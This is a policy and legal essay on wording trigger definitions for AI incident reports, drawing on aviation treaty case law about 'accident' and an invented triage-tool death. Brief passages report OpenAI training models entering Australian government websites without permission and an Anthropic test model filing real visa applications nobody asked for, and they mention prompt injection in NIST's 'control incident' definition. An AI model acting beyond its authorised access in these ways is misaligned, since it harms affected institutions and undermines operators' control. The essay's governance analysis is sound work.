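# Defining a reportable AI incident without first establishing its cause

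## What a trigger definition does, and how cause gets into it

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system harms people, property or rights, or nearly does. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants have long had to report harmful events and near misses, and governments are now extending the practice to AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that California has since followed with SB 53, and that similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

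Every law that creates a duty to report, investigate or pay for an incident has to state which events trigger that duty. The wording that does this is called a trigger definition. Cause makes this definition hard to write, because most people think of an AI incident as harm that an AI system caused, and when the report is due, often nobody knows whether the system caused the harm.

### Reports, investigations and payments

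A trigger definition can start a report, an investigation or a payment, and a mistake costs something different in each case.

A definition that only triggers reports can be loose, because an unnecessary report does less harm than a missing one. An unnecessary report means some paperwork for a company and some reading for an official. It need not carry much stigma either. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident under the Act. When a report is missing, nobody later in the process can correct the mistake, since a regulator cannot investigate a death it never heard of.

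Investigations need experts, access to records, and time. A regulator who had to investigate every false alarm would soon do none of the investigations properly, which is a reason to narrow the trigger or let the regulator choose what to investigate. Investigators can still close a case if they find nothing, but payments are harder to undo. A mistaken payment wrongs the party who paid, and few people would ask a bereaved family for the money back. Lawmakers therefore tend to want more proof before requiring payment, though some schemes pay without it.

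One definition often does several of these jobs at once. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that the definition of an AI incident affects what companies monitor and report and what gets investigated, and that under the new laws it also settles obligations and liabilities. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that systems built both to learn from accidents and to hold companies accountable are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. A voluntary scheme run by an agency that can also issue fines, for example, will deter the people it needs to hear from. Similarly, if the wording that triggers a report also exposes a company to damages, its lawyers will read that wording strictly to limit the risk, and the company will report less.

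### A death after triage

In an invented case, a hospital's emergency department uses an AI triage tool, software that estimates how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A patient comes in short of breath, and the tool rates them as low risk. A nurse looks the patient over, agrees, and sends them to the waiting room, where they die.

Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses using an AI triage tool like this one identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and the department's flow times fell. So a death after a low rating is not in itself evidence that anything went wrong with the software.

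- On day 1, the hospital knows that the patient died, that the tool was in use, what rating it gave and that the nurse agreed. It does not know what the patient died of.
- By day 15, a post-mortem has found a blood clot in the lungs. The rating now looks wrong. Someone has also noticed that the blood-oxygen field in the tool's log is empty, but nobody knows whether that mattered, or whether a higher rating would have saved the patient.
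- By day 200, the vendor's engineers have established that the tool treats a missing oxygen reading as a normal one. Medical reviewers think prompt treatment would probably have saved the patient. The nurse honestly cannot say whether the decision would have been different without the tool. No court has ruled on whether the vendor, the hospital or the nurse did anything wrong.

AI systems are complicated enough that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, according to In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). Establishing the medical cause of a patient's harm can need a separate formal inquiry, even when no software is involved. Healthcare Today's *Hospital discharge contributed to death of young mother* (2026) describes a case in which a coroner found that a hospital's decision not to admit a 25-year-old with chest pain and breathing difficulties had contributed to her death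 the next day. Reporting deadlines are much shorter. SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days to report the events it covers, and 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Why the order matters

Investigations find causes, but an outside investigation usually starts because somebody reported something. A definition that makes reporting depend on cause therefore requires the investigation's finding before the report that would prompt it. If a rule covers only deaths "caused by" an AI system, the hospital has no clear duty to report on day 1, an arguable one on day 15, and something close to a firm one around day 200. By then, every other hospital with the same tool has been using it for more than six months while it reads blank fields as healthy lungs.

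The hospital or the vendor can investigate first and report afterwards, so one could object that there is no real circle here, but OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how this tends to delay reports. In June, OpenAI models in internal training got into four Australian government websites without permission. The company found this in mid-August while reviewing old training runs. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that it told two of the affected agencies on 10 September, a third on 18 September and the fourth on 24 September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. The case is evidence of companies' habits more than of the effects of a definition's wording, since Fischer and Presta describe a field in which companies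 largely decide for themselves what to report and when. But a definition built on cause would give companies a legal right to wait until they had finished investigating.

Requiring a known cause would also give control of the trigger to the developer, which has the most to lose from reporting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that developers may not use the best available methods of causal analysis and have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Even a willing company may never find the cause, and the duty to report might then never take effect. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which draws on years of running that public catalogue of AI harms, warns that a system's logs may record too little and that someone may corrupt or destroy them.

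A reporting form can include a question about cause without making the duty to report depend on the answer. The European Commission's template includes the question "What is the likely cause?" and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has proposed collecting detailed causal categories from the outset, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. A hospital can write "unknown" on either form on day 1, but if the duty to report depended on cause, the hospital would need to know the cause to tell whether it had to report at all.

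### Four parts of a definition

Most trigger definitions have four parts: an event, an outcome, a link element (the words that connect the AI system, or the event, to the harm), and the degree of certainty that the person reporting must have. Separating these parts makes it easier to see where a definition refers to cause. The AI Incident Database's short definition contains all four.

| Part | What it settles | Wording in the AI Incident Database | The triage case |
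|---|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | "event" | The tool gives a low rating and the nurse agrees |
| Outcome | What harm, if any, has to follow | "harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment | The patient dies |
| Link element | How the AI system and the harm must connect | "implicated" | The rating came before the death and bore on the patient's care |
| Certainty | How sure the person reporting must be | "alleged" | A complaint from the family is enough |

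These are all parts of the trigger, which is one element of a complete reporting duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe and a consequence for failing to report.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. This is a much stronger link than "implicated", and the definition has no wording on how certain the link must be. A company may therefore reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report until it knows that the event led to the harm. Adding a few words on certainty fixes this without changing the link. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to start the reporting period, and the first report may be incomplete (law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025).

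Definitions based on outcomes can also be hard to apply, especially when they use words of degree. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the question of how to judge uniformly whether an incident is "serious" at the stage of identifying it. Death is easy to recognise on day 1, but a serious injury to someone's health may not be.

### But-for cause, root cause and legal fault

"Cause" has at least three meanings in this field, and in the triage case they come apart.

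A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. This is how Paeth and colleagues understand the link between an AI system and a harm, and they add that the answer can be unattainable, because it concerns a world that never existed. For the triage tool, the answer depends on a chain. Suppose reviewers put a 60% chance on the nurse choosing a higher rating had there been no tool, a 90% chance on a higher rating bringing prompt treatment, and a 70% chance on prompt treatment saving the patient, each figure assuming the step before it. The chance that the patient would have lived is then

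0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38.

Although each step is more likely than not, the whole chain is less likely than not. That result depends on comparing what happened with a world with no tool. If the comparison is instead with a world where the tool gave a high rating, which the nurse would have followed 95% of the time, the probability is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.60. The patient and the medical evidence are the same, but the tool is now a probable but-for cause, only because the alternative is a better tool and not an unaided nurse. The figures are made up, but the ambiguity is real, and a phrase like "caused by" doesn't specify which comparison to use.

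A root cause is the underlying failure that an investigation finds behind an event. Here the root cause is that a missing reading was treated as a normal one, and the engineers can be confident of that on day 200 even while the but-for question stays open. Outsiders seldom find the root cause. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, found that an AI system's goal is nearly always known and its technology often knowable, but that identifying the technical failure takes expert analysis. Investigators also have some choice about where to stop. One might settle on the code, another on the screen that let staff leave the field blank, and a third on a shift with too few nurses.

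Legal fault means that someone breached a duty and the law holds them answerable for it. It can be absent even when the other two are clear. Everyone may agree which model broke into a computer system, for example, and still find no one legally at fault. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta argue that when an AI system breaks in on its own, there is no clear responsible party.

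A definition of a reportable incident does not need to include legal fault, and root causes should be left to the end of an inquiry. Drafters may want to include the but-for question, whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, because it looks like common sense. Paeth and colleagues think uncertainty about the answer should not deter reporting, and note that similar uncertainty has not stopped aviation or cybersecurity from collecting reports.

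### Open and quiet wording

Some definitions require cause openly, with phrases such as "caused by", "leads to" or "results in". All of these presuppose a but-for cause or something close to it. Adding "indirectly", as the OECD does, allows a longer chain between the system and the harm but still requires a causal link.

Other words bring cause into a definition less obviously. To call an event a "malfunction", one must know how the system was meant to behave and that it failed to, which is a good part of the way to a root cause. Requiring a malfunction may also leave out serious harms, since any triage tool will rate some very sick patients as low risk while working exactly as its makers intended. Paeth and colleagues note that their database includes many harms with no technical failing behind them, deepfakes among them. The word causes little trouble in the OECD's definition, where "development"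 and "use" are alternatives to it, but a definition that relied on malfunction alone would exclude a great deal. A definition can also depend on legal fault through the harms it lists. The OECD's list includes "a breach of obligations under the applicable law", which somebody has to establish.

Exclusions for misuse have a similar effect. Suppose a rule covered deaths involving triage tools except where staff had misused the tool. The vendor could argue that leaving the oxygen field blank was misuse, and whether anyone had owed a report on day 1 would then depend on how the dispute over day 200's findings was settled.

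The word "uninstructed" is a more recent example. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a set of voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents, uses the term "control incident" for a case where an agent undermines its operator's limits by doing something both significant and "uninstructed". A footnote counts actions as instructed if they result from an adversarial prompt injection, meaning text that an attacker plants for the agent to read and obey. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, though nobody had told it to. If a prompt injection had caused it to file the same applications,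 they would have fallen outside the definition, so an operator has to work out why its agent acted before it can be sure what kind of incident it has.

Even the word "accident" includes such a condition, since it nominally excludes harm that somebody intended. Airlines and passengers have litigated its meaning for decades, because the treaties on international air carriage make an airline liable for a passenger's injury only if an accident caused it.

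## How air law separated the accident from the injury

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 is a treaty on what airlines owe to international passengers and the owners of baggage and cargo. Under Article 17, an airline is liable for a passenger's death or bodily injury "if the accident which caused the damage so sustained took place" on board, or while the passenger was getting on or off. For baggage, the convention uses a wider term, making the airline liable if "the occurrence" that caused the damage took place during the carriage by air. The governing French text has the same contrast, between *accident* and *événement*. The treaty's modern successor, the Montreal Convention of 1999, keeps "accident" for passengers and uses "event" for baggage.

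The drafters defined neither word, so courts have had to work out what makes an occurrence an accident. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air France v. Saks* (1985) is generally regarded as the leading decision, and courts in Britain and Australia have built on it.

### How "accident" entered the treaty

The requirement that an accident cause the passenger's injury was added late and appeared in neither of two earlier drafts. The first draft, written at a conference in Paris in 1925, made carriers liable for "accidents, losses, breakdowns, and delays" together. The draft that went to Warsaw four years later covered any damage sustained during carriage.

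At Warsaw, delegates wanted separate rules for passengers and baggage, mainly because they thought an airline should be liable for baggage from the moment it accepted it, but for passengers only from boarding. The official who presented the draft thought this distinction was too hard to write down, and unnecessary because a carrier that had taken reasonable measures would escape liability anyway. A majority disagreed and sent the text to a drafting committee. The committee returned it a few days later with "accident" in one article and "occurrence" in the other, and the conference approved both with little discussion.

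The U.S. Supreme Court inferred that the drafters meant the two words to differ, partly because the committee's president had spoken of setting out "the causes of liability for persons" before those for goods. This is weak evidence, because delegates who only wanted two starting times could have ended up with two words by chance. But the records contain no better explanation, and judges normally assume that different words in parallel articles mean different things.

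In 1971 a conference in Guatemala City tried to remove the difference. Its protocol, reprinted in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1982), would have made an airline liable for the "event which caused the death or injury" of a passenger, and it also used "event" for baggage. Sweden's delegate argued that "accident" was too narrow. The protocol excluded harm that resulted "solely from the state of health of the passenger". The conference adopted it by 36 votes to 6, and 21 states signed, according to the U.S. Department of State Bulletin (1971). It needed thirty ratifications and a minimum share of the world's air traffic, and it never came into force.

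Under the protocol, a passenger would no longer have had to show that anything unusual happened, but the airline could have argued that the passenger's own health was the only cause of the injury, and somebody would have had to investigate that. The word "solely" would at least have kept this exception narrow.

### A deaf ear and a normal flight

Valerie Saks flew from Paris to Los Angeles with Air France on 16 November 1980. The flight went smoothly until the descent, when she felt severe pressure and pain in her left ear. She told nobody on the crew. Five days later a doctor concluded that she had become permanently deaf in that ear.

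Saks sued, blaming negligent maintenance and operation of the cabin's pressurisation system. But the post-flight reports, the pilot's sworn statement and passenger testimony indicated that the system had worked normally. She therefore argued that "accident" meant any hazard of air travel, including ordinary changes in cabin pressure. The trial court ruled for Air France without a trial. A divided federal appeals court reversed, holding airlines liable for injuries that result from the inherent risks of flying.

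The Supreme Court reversed again, unanimously, in an opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. Much of the opinion depends on the fact that people use "accident" both for an event that hurts someone and for the injury itself. O'Connor quoted an English judge, Lord Lindley, who observed in 1903 that when nobody knows the cause of a loss, people will certainly call the loss an accident. If Article 17 used the word in that sense, Saks would have won, because her deafness was unexpected and nobody had intended it. However, the article refers to an accident that *caused* the damage, so the accident and the injury have to be two different things. A passenger must therefore identify an event, and showing that the injury was unexpected is not enough.

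The event must be "an unexpected or unusual event or happening that is external to the passenger". O'Connor drew this definition from French legal usage, a 1979 French appeal decision and earlier American cases. She wanted courts to apply it flexibly. She noted that lower courts had applied Article 17 to terrorist attacks, a hijacking, and a drunken passenger who fell and injured another. They had refused to apply it to a passenger whose hernia got worse from sitting through a normal flight, and to one who fainted while waiting for baggage.

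An Article 17 accident can therefore be deliberate. English judges have accepted that a man's indecent assault on the teenage girl in the next seat was an accident. The Court of Appeal's *Barclay v British Airways Plc* (2008), which reviews the English cases, notes that her claim still failed because the resulting depression did not count as "bodily injury".

O'Connor also made the causal part of the rule easier to satisfy. "Any injury is the product of a chain of causes", she wrote, and a passenger need only prove that one link in that chain was an unusual or unexpected external event. It need not be the main cause, the last one or the root cause. She cited a New York case in which the court found an accident after a passenger testified that a sudden dive had changed the cabin pressure and damaged their hearing. Saks suffered much the same harm in much the same way, from a change of pressure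 acting on the ear, but without a dive.

Nobody had to explain why the aircraft dived, and the passenger did not have to show that the pilot was careless. Under the Warsaw Convention, an airline could defend itself by proving that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the damage. O'Connor held that whether an event was an "accident" depends on the nature of the event, and she treated the airline's care in preventing it as a separate question for that defence. She admitted that the two inquiries may sometimes be similar, and this overlap later became a problem.

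### Why the Court refused the investigators' definition

The appeals court had taken its definition of "accident" from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, a separate treaty. The part it quoted covers an occurrence associated with an aircraft's operation from when people board until they have all left. That description includes a normal change in cabin pressure.

The Supreme Court declined to use Annex 13's definition because, O'Connor wrote, the annex expressly applies to accident investigations and not to what airlines owe their passengers. Its wording also treats "accident" and "occurrence" as the same thing, so adopting it would have erased the contrast between the passenger and baggage articles. These arguments are about the text, and the Court did not discuss whether a broad definition might suit an investigation better than a claim for money.

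Lord Mance, a judge in the British thrombosis litigation of 2005, came closer to that point in a passage the Court of Appeal quotes. He wrote that the appeals court's approach would have exposed airlines to claims for any injury from a hazard of flying, even if nothing untoward had happened or the problem was internal to the passenger. He added that it would have been narrower than the *Saks* test in one respect, because it covered only hazards with some connection to aviation and so might not have covered an assault by a stranger.

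An event can therefore be an "accident" under either definition without being one under the other, and neither definition is mistaken. An airline that had to pay whenever a passenger reacted badly to a normal pressure change would be insuring its passengers' health, a concern that investigators don't have. A legislature that copied a broad reporting definition of "AI incident" into a compensation law would be doing what the appeals court did in *Saks*. A reporting law that borrowed Article 17's "accident" would have the opposite problem of missing harms for which nobody could yet identify an unusual event.

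### Whether a refusal is an event

Abid Hanson, a doctor with asthma, was flying home to San Francisco after a family holiday in Egypt. Olympic Airways had seated him and his wife, Rubina Husain, three rows in front of the smoking section. Husain asked a flight attendant three times to move him, twice before take-off and once after people had started to smoke. The attendant told them to sit down, then said the plane was "totally full" and she was too busy. After the third request she said Hanson could swap with another passenger, but Husain would have to ask. The plane in fact had 11 empty seats. About two hours into the flight the smoke got thicker, and Hanson walked forward to find fresher air. He died despite two injections of epinephrine.

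In *Olympic Airways v. Husain* (2004), the airline argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the case was like *Saks*. It said the event that produced the injury was cigarette smoke, which was normal on its flights at the time, so Hanson, like Saks, had reacted to the normal operation of the aircraft. It also argued that the attendant had only failed to act, and that a failure to act is not an event.

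Six justices disagreed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for them that several events usually combine to cause an injury, and that there is no coherent way to single out one as *the* event that caused it. The smoke and the refusal both contributed to the death, so it was enough if the refusal was unusual. To address inaction, Thomas imagined a passenger who collapses and will die unless the plane lands within an hour. A suitable airport is 30 minutes away, and airline policy is to divert, but the crew flies on. Thomas thought it would be strange to say that nothing unusual had happened on that flight. He also thought that rejecting an explicit request is an event in the ordinary meaning of the word.

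Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, and O'Connor, who had written *Saks*, joined the main parts of the dissent. Scalia pointed out that "accident" can mean something unintended or something unusual, and that *Saks* had adopted the second sense. Leaving the stove on by mistake is an accident in the first sense, but it is less obvious that an omission can be an unusual *event*. Appeal courts in England and the Australian state of Victoria had recently held that it cannot. On the Victorian court's approach, if a pilot forgets to lower the landing gear, the accident is the belly landing, not the forgetting. Scalia thought the treaty's members should interpret it the same way, and that the majority's dictionary definitions of "event" only restated the question. He noted that an American appeals court had already ruled out liability in circumstances very similar to those of the crew that flies on,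 and he did not think a harsh result showed that the reading was wrong.

The landing-gear example works because a crash follows the omission. Hanson's death involved no such event; he stayed near smoke that was there anyway. A rule that requires a dramatic event after the omission will miss harms of this kind, and the majority's approach seems better suited to them. The disagreement mattered less in Hanson's case than the opinions suggest. England's Court of Appeal had called inaction "the antithesis of an accident", but it had also said that it had no difficulty with the result in his case, because the refusal was part of a more complex incident in which he was exposed to smoke in unusual circumstances.

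The majority did not explain how to judge whether a refusal is unusual. Olympic had not contested on appeal the finding that the attendant's conduct was unusual by the standards of the industry and the airline's own policy, so the Court assumed that it was. But if conduct is unusual *because* it breaks industry standards, deciding whether there was an accident becomes much like deciding whether someone was at fault. The Court distanced itself from the appeals court's language about failing to act on a known risk, which it thought came too close to negligence. In a rule about AI, the word "unusual" could bring legal fault into the definition of an incident in the same way.

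Husain still had to prove that the accident led to the death. There was no autopsy, for religious reasons, but the trial court found that the flight attendant's refusal to move the passenger helped cause his death, and nobody challenged its findings of fact before the Supreme Court. A causal link can sometimes be proved without a complete medical explanation.

Scalia's proposed next step shows how awkward such proof can be. He would have sent the case back to the trial court to consider the attendant's statement that the plane was full, which was an act rather than an omission. The trial court would then have had to decide whether Husain, who was unwilling to ask a stranger to swap seats, would have searched for an empty seat if she had known there were any. This but-for question resembles the one about what the triage nurse would have done without the software.

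### Blood clots on ordinary flights

Husain could point to a refusal, but passengers who developed deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, had more trouble identifying anything that had happened to them on board.

In February 2000, Brian Povey flew from Sydney to London and started back three days after setting out. He alleged that the flights gave him a clot, which led to a stroke and lasting pain and breathing difficulties. He blamed the cramped seating, the crew for discouraging movement and serving alcohol, tea and coffee, and the lack of any warning. The airlines asked the courts to dismiss the claim before trial, so the judges took his allegations as true and considered only whether what he described could be an accident.

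In *Povey v Qantas Airways Limited* (2005), four judges of the High Court of Australia, writing together, asked only what had happened on board to cause the injury and whether it was unusual or unexpected. They found that nothing out of the ordinary had happened. Povey's own statement of claim described the conditions as standard for such flights.

Povey's lawyers had tried to present the missing warning as an event by calling it a "failure to warn". The judges thought this wording misleading. The absence of a warning is only a failure if somebody had a duty to give one, and they saw no basis for importing such a duty from negligence law into the treaty. The wording also shifted attention from what happened on board to what should have happened. An airline could also have warned passengers when they booked, so it was not clear why the lack of a warning should count as something that happened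 on the flight.

The court dismissed the appeal by six votes to one (ODG archive, 2005). Justice McHugh, dissenting, would have accepted as an accident any conduct by an airline's employees that causes an injury nobody intended or could reasonably foresee. On that view, a trial court could find that serving alcohol or encouraging passengers to stay seated was an accident. This would help passengers whose injuries develop slowly, but it would make the cabin crew's routine work a possible accident, and whether an accident had occurred would depend on what the airline could have foreseen.

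The British claims ended the same way in December 2005. Eight claims from what had been a large group reached the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, according to Mondaq (2006). The passengers argued on economic grounds that an airline should bear the risk of the conditions in its cabin because it controls them, can take precautions and can buy insurance, according to the Law Gazette's *Personal Injury* law report. The judges replied that the treaty's wording took priority and did not allow for this analysis. The passengers' argument is a respectable case for a different rule, which some compensation schemes follow, but it would make the word "accident" in the treaty redundant.

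In *Deep Vein Thrombosis and Air Travel Group Litigation*, the Lords also held that an accident must be unintended and unexpected from the victim's point of view, whatever the person responsible for it intended. A planned hijacking can therefore be an accident. The test did not help the thrombosis claimants because, although they had not expected a clot, they had every reason to expect cramped seats.

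The ruling does not exclude harm merely because it develops slowly. Lord Mance thought that an unexpected event need not be sudden or noticeable, and he sympathised with an example from a judge in Victoria, Australia, of a pressurisation system that malfunctions continuously and injures people. A process lasting the whole flight can qualify as an accident if it is abnormal. The thrombosis claims failed because the seats, the service and the lack of warnings about clots were all normal.

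That makes the test depend heavily on industry practice. The Lords left open whether an airline's failure to give its usual warning would be an accident if airlines had an established practice of warning passengers. If it would, a passenger would have a better claim against an airline that usually warns than against one that never does. An industry could then reduce its liability by keeping its standards uniformly low.

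The boundary also doesn't closely follow the risks of flying. A blood clot from hours in an airline seat is closer to an inherent risk of flying than an assault by a stranger is, but only the assault counts as an accident. Yet a British government answer in Hansard (2003) said claimants must show an accident because the Convention is meant to cover risks inherent to air travel, not damage that happens to occur in flight.

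### The triage death under the same test

A rule for AI could copy Article 17's structure by requiring a hospital or vendor to pay if an accident in the use of a triage tool caused a patient's death. In the invented case of the patient with a blood clot in the lungs, the family could point to several events as the accident.

| Candidate | When the hospital knows of it | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
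| The death | Day 1 | No, because it is the injury |
| The low rating | Day 1 | Only if the rating was unusual, and the tool rates many patients as low risk |
| The nurse's agreement | Day 1 | Probably not, unless it broke with normal practice |
| The blank oxygen field | Day 15 | Probably, if staff normally fill it in |
| The tool's treatment of a blank as a normal reading | Day 200 | Open to dispute, because the tool does this every time |

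The last row is the most worrying. The tool handles every missing reading the same way, so the vendor could argue that the patient died during the tool's usual, normal and expected operation, as Air France did about its pressurisation system. The family would answer that no patient expects software to treat a blank as a healthy result. If the court looked to industry practice, as Lord Mance did, the outcome might depend on how other vendors' tools handle blanks. A flaw that the whole industry shares could then pass as normal operation, even though it would harm more patients than a fault in one machine.

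The family would have a better case for treating the blank field as the accident. They would not have to show why it was blank, who left it blank, or whether the vendor should have planned for blanks. The nurse's part in the decision would not defeat the claim, because only one link in the chain of causes has to be unusual. If a relative had asked the nurse three times for a second look and the nurse had refused, against hospital policy, the refusal might also be an accident under the majority's reasoning in *Olympic Airways v. Husain*.

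The family would still have to answer the but-for question by proving that the blank field led to the death. But requiring an unusual event, unlike a bare "caused by", helps show which alternative the court should consider, because an unusual event implies a usual one to compare it with. Here the usual event is a nurse entering the oxygen reading. If the tool would then have given a high rating, the patient would probably have lived, on the invented figures used earlier. Those figures do not make survival probable if the comparison is with a nurse who has no tool.

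This help disappears when the harm is spread thinly across many people. Suppose a different triage tool rated every patient over 80 slightly too low. Over a few years, some patients would die who would otherwise have lived, and a statistician might be able to estimate how many. But no single rating would look unusual, and each family would be in Povey's position. The families could argue that the whole process was abnormal, like the continuously malfunctioning pressurisation system, but only if they knew how the tool should have rated patients over 80.

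Courts can take years to settle such questions. Saks flew in 1980 and the Supreme Court ruled in 1985; Povey flew in 2000 and lost his case in 2005. A hospital deciding on day 1 whether to file a report does not have that long, and it has no evidence yet that the low rating was unusual.

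## Air accidents that nobody can explain

Under *Saks*, an airline is liable when an unexpected or unusual event outside the passenger causes an injury. Courts still disagree about whether the passenger has to show why the event happened, and about whose expectations count, since a landing that shocks a passenger can be routine for the pilot.

### Spilled coffee and a fall on the stairs

In 2015 a six-year-old girl was sitting next to her father on a flight from Mallorca to Vienna. The crew served him a cup of hot coffee, which tipped over on his tray table and scalded her chest. Nobody could establish whether the table was faulty or the aircraft's vibration had moved the cup.

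The airline, Niki Luftfahrt, argued that an "accident" requires a hazard typical of aviation. An Austrian appeal court agreed and rejected the girl's claim for €8,500, because she had no evidence of such a hazard. Austria's Supreme Court then referred the question to the EU's highest court, which interprets the Montreal Convention for member states because the EU is itself a party. The result was the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GN v ZU* (2019), which lawyers usually call *Niki Luftfahrt*. The Austrian judges had set out three possible rules:

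- If an accident requires an aviation hazard, the girl loses, because nobody knows what moved the cup.
- If it does not, she wins, and what moved the cup is irrelevant.
- If the airline has to pay unless it proves that the spill had nothing to do with the aircraft, she wins, because nobody knows what moved the cup.

The EU judges chose the second rule. They defined an accident as "an unforeseen, harmful and involuntary event", and held that the word covers every case on board in which an object used to serve passengers injures a passenger. They did not think this would ruin airlines, which can limit or escape liability under other articles of the Convention.

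Everyone in that case at least agreed that a cup had tipped over. In *JR v Austrian Airlines AG* (2022), the same court considered a passenger who simply fell. JR was leaving an aircraft in Vienna by mobile stairs, with a handbag in one hand and her two-year-old son on the other arm. Her husband, just ahead of her, almost fell near the bottom. She fell in the same place and broke her forearm.

JR said the steps were slippery and oily. The trial court found that they were wet but neither slippery nor oily. They had a non-slip surface, a technical inspection body had tested them, and other passengers had come down before her without falling or complaining. The court could not determine why she had fallen, and dismissed her claim for €4,675.

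The EU judges held that a fall on such stairs "for no ascertainable reason" is an accident, even if the airline has met all its safety duties. They simply applied the definition from the coffee case to the fall. On this approach, explanations matter only afterwards, in deciding how much the airline owes. It can reduce that amount by proving that the passenger's own carelessness, such as not holding the handrail, contributed to the harm, though the judges added that a parent carrying a small child may have good reason to let go.

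### The same slip from two causes

English courts would probably agree about the coffee but not about the stairs. In *Barclay v British Airways* (2008), the Court of Appeal gave a crew member tripping and spilling hot coffee on a passenger as a plain example of an accident.

Beverley Barclay was edging sideways to her seat on a flight from Phoenix to London, leaning back because the seats in front were reclined. Her foot slipped on a plastic strip in the floor and she injured her knee. The strip was a standard fitting in its normal condition, so her lawyer argued that the slip itself was the accident. Lord Justice Thomas objected that a passenger could slip in the same way because of a medical condition, and the lawyer would not have claimed that the airline was liable then. If the slip is identical in both cases, it is hard to see how it can make only one of them an accident.

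Lord Justice Laws, who gave the judgment, also worried that if slipping on a normal floor were an accident, an injured passenger could nearly always name some event that would qualify. He ruled against Barclay, concluding that an accident has to be distinct from the aircraft's normal operation and to happen "independently of anything done or omitted by the passenger".

In the thrombosis litigation, Baroness Hale, a senior judge, had already taken a view much closer to the later EU one. She said that if she fell over on a flight to New York and broke her arm, everyone would agree that the fall was the accident, whatever the reason for it. This fits the distinction in *Saks* between the accident and the injury, because the fall is separate from the fracture. Laws thought her approach gave too little weight to the requirement that the event be external to the passenger.

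*Tearing up the definition of accident under the Montreal Convention* (2022), from the barristers' set Deka Chambers, makes the same objection to the stairs ruling as Thomas, that the airline is liable for a fall with no explanation but not for an identical fall with a medical explanation. The objection is correct but less damaging than it sounds, because any rule has to settle the cases that nobody can explain. An unexplained fall may have come from a slick step or a weak knee. The EU judges resolve that doubt in the passenger's favour, and the English judges in the airline's.

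### Who is able to find out

The best argument for the wide reading is that the airline is usually the only party that can investigate. A scalded child cannot test a tray table or read an aircraft's vibration data. Jennifer Moore, the plaintiff in an American case, fell from the last step of a mobile staircase at Heathrow. The staircase was taken away for inspection under British Airways' policy, and her expert had to estimate the height of the steps from photographs. If passengers have to explain the event, airlines benefit from keeping poor records. Under the wide reading, airlines have a reason to find out what happened, because an explanation might reduce what they owe.

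The treaty's history supports the narrow reading. As the EU judges themselves recounted in *Niki Luftfahrt*, the original draft of the Montreal Convention made airlines liable for an "event" that injured a passenger. The negotiators replaced "event" with "accident" because they thought "event" would cover all circumstances and produce too much litigation. A reading that makes almost every fall an accident restores much of the liability they rejected. The point about evidence is also weaker in JR's case than in the girl's. A court had already examined the stairs in detail and found nothing wrong with them, so the airline was paying for a fall that could have happened on any wet staircase.

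The narrow reading seems defensible as a rule about money, but it would be much worse as a rule about reports. It would exclude failures that nobody has yet explained, which are the ones nobody knows how to fix.

### Unexpected to whom?

The EU court's definition requires an "unforeseen" event, and in *YL v Altenrhein Luftfahrt GmbH* (2021) the court had to decide from whose perspective the event must be unforeseen. YL claimed that a hard landing at St. Gallen/Altenrhein, in Switzerland, had injured a disc in her spine. The flight recorder showed a vertical load of 1.8 times the force of gravity (1.8 g), below the manufacturer's limit of 2 g for the landing gear and structure. The airport lies among mountains, where a hard landing is safer than one that is too soft, and nobody had found any pilot error.

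The judges looked to the flight manual and the aircraft's operating limits rather than to what YL herself had expected. Passengers' expectations differ, so relying on them would make the same landing an accident for some passengers and not for others. A landing within the operating limits is not an accident, however hard it feels, if the crew also follows the applicable procedures and takes account of best practice.

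This is hard to reconcile with the stairs ruling a year later, since the stairs were also in order. The judges were probably looking at different events. YL complained about the landing, which could be compared with a normal range, while JR complained about her fall, which could not. If JR had said that the accident was the use of wet stairs, she might have lost. Similarly, a passenger thrown to the floor by a 1.8 g landing might argue that the fall was the accident. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which event the injured person picks.

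In *Moore v. British Airways PLC* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit judged what counts as unexpected from the viewpoint of passengers in general, rather than that of the individual passenger. Moore's staircase had twenty-odd steps about 7.4 inches high, followed by a last drop of about 13 inches to the ground, and nobody warned her. British Airways argued that such staircases were routine across the industry, and Moore's lawyer had no evidence that this one was unusual.

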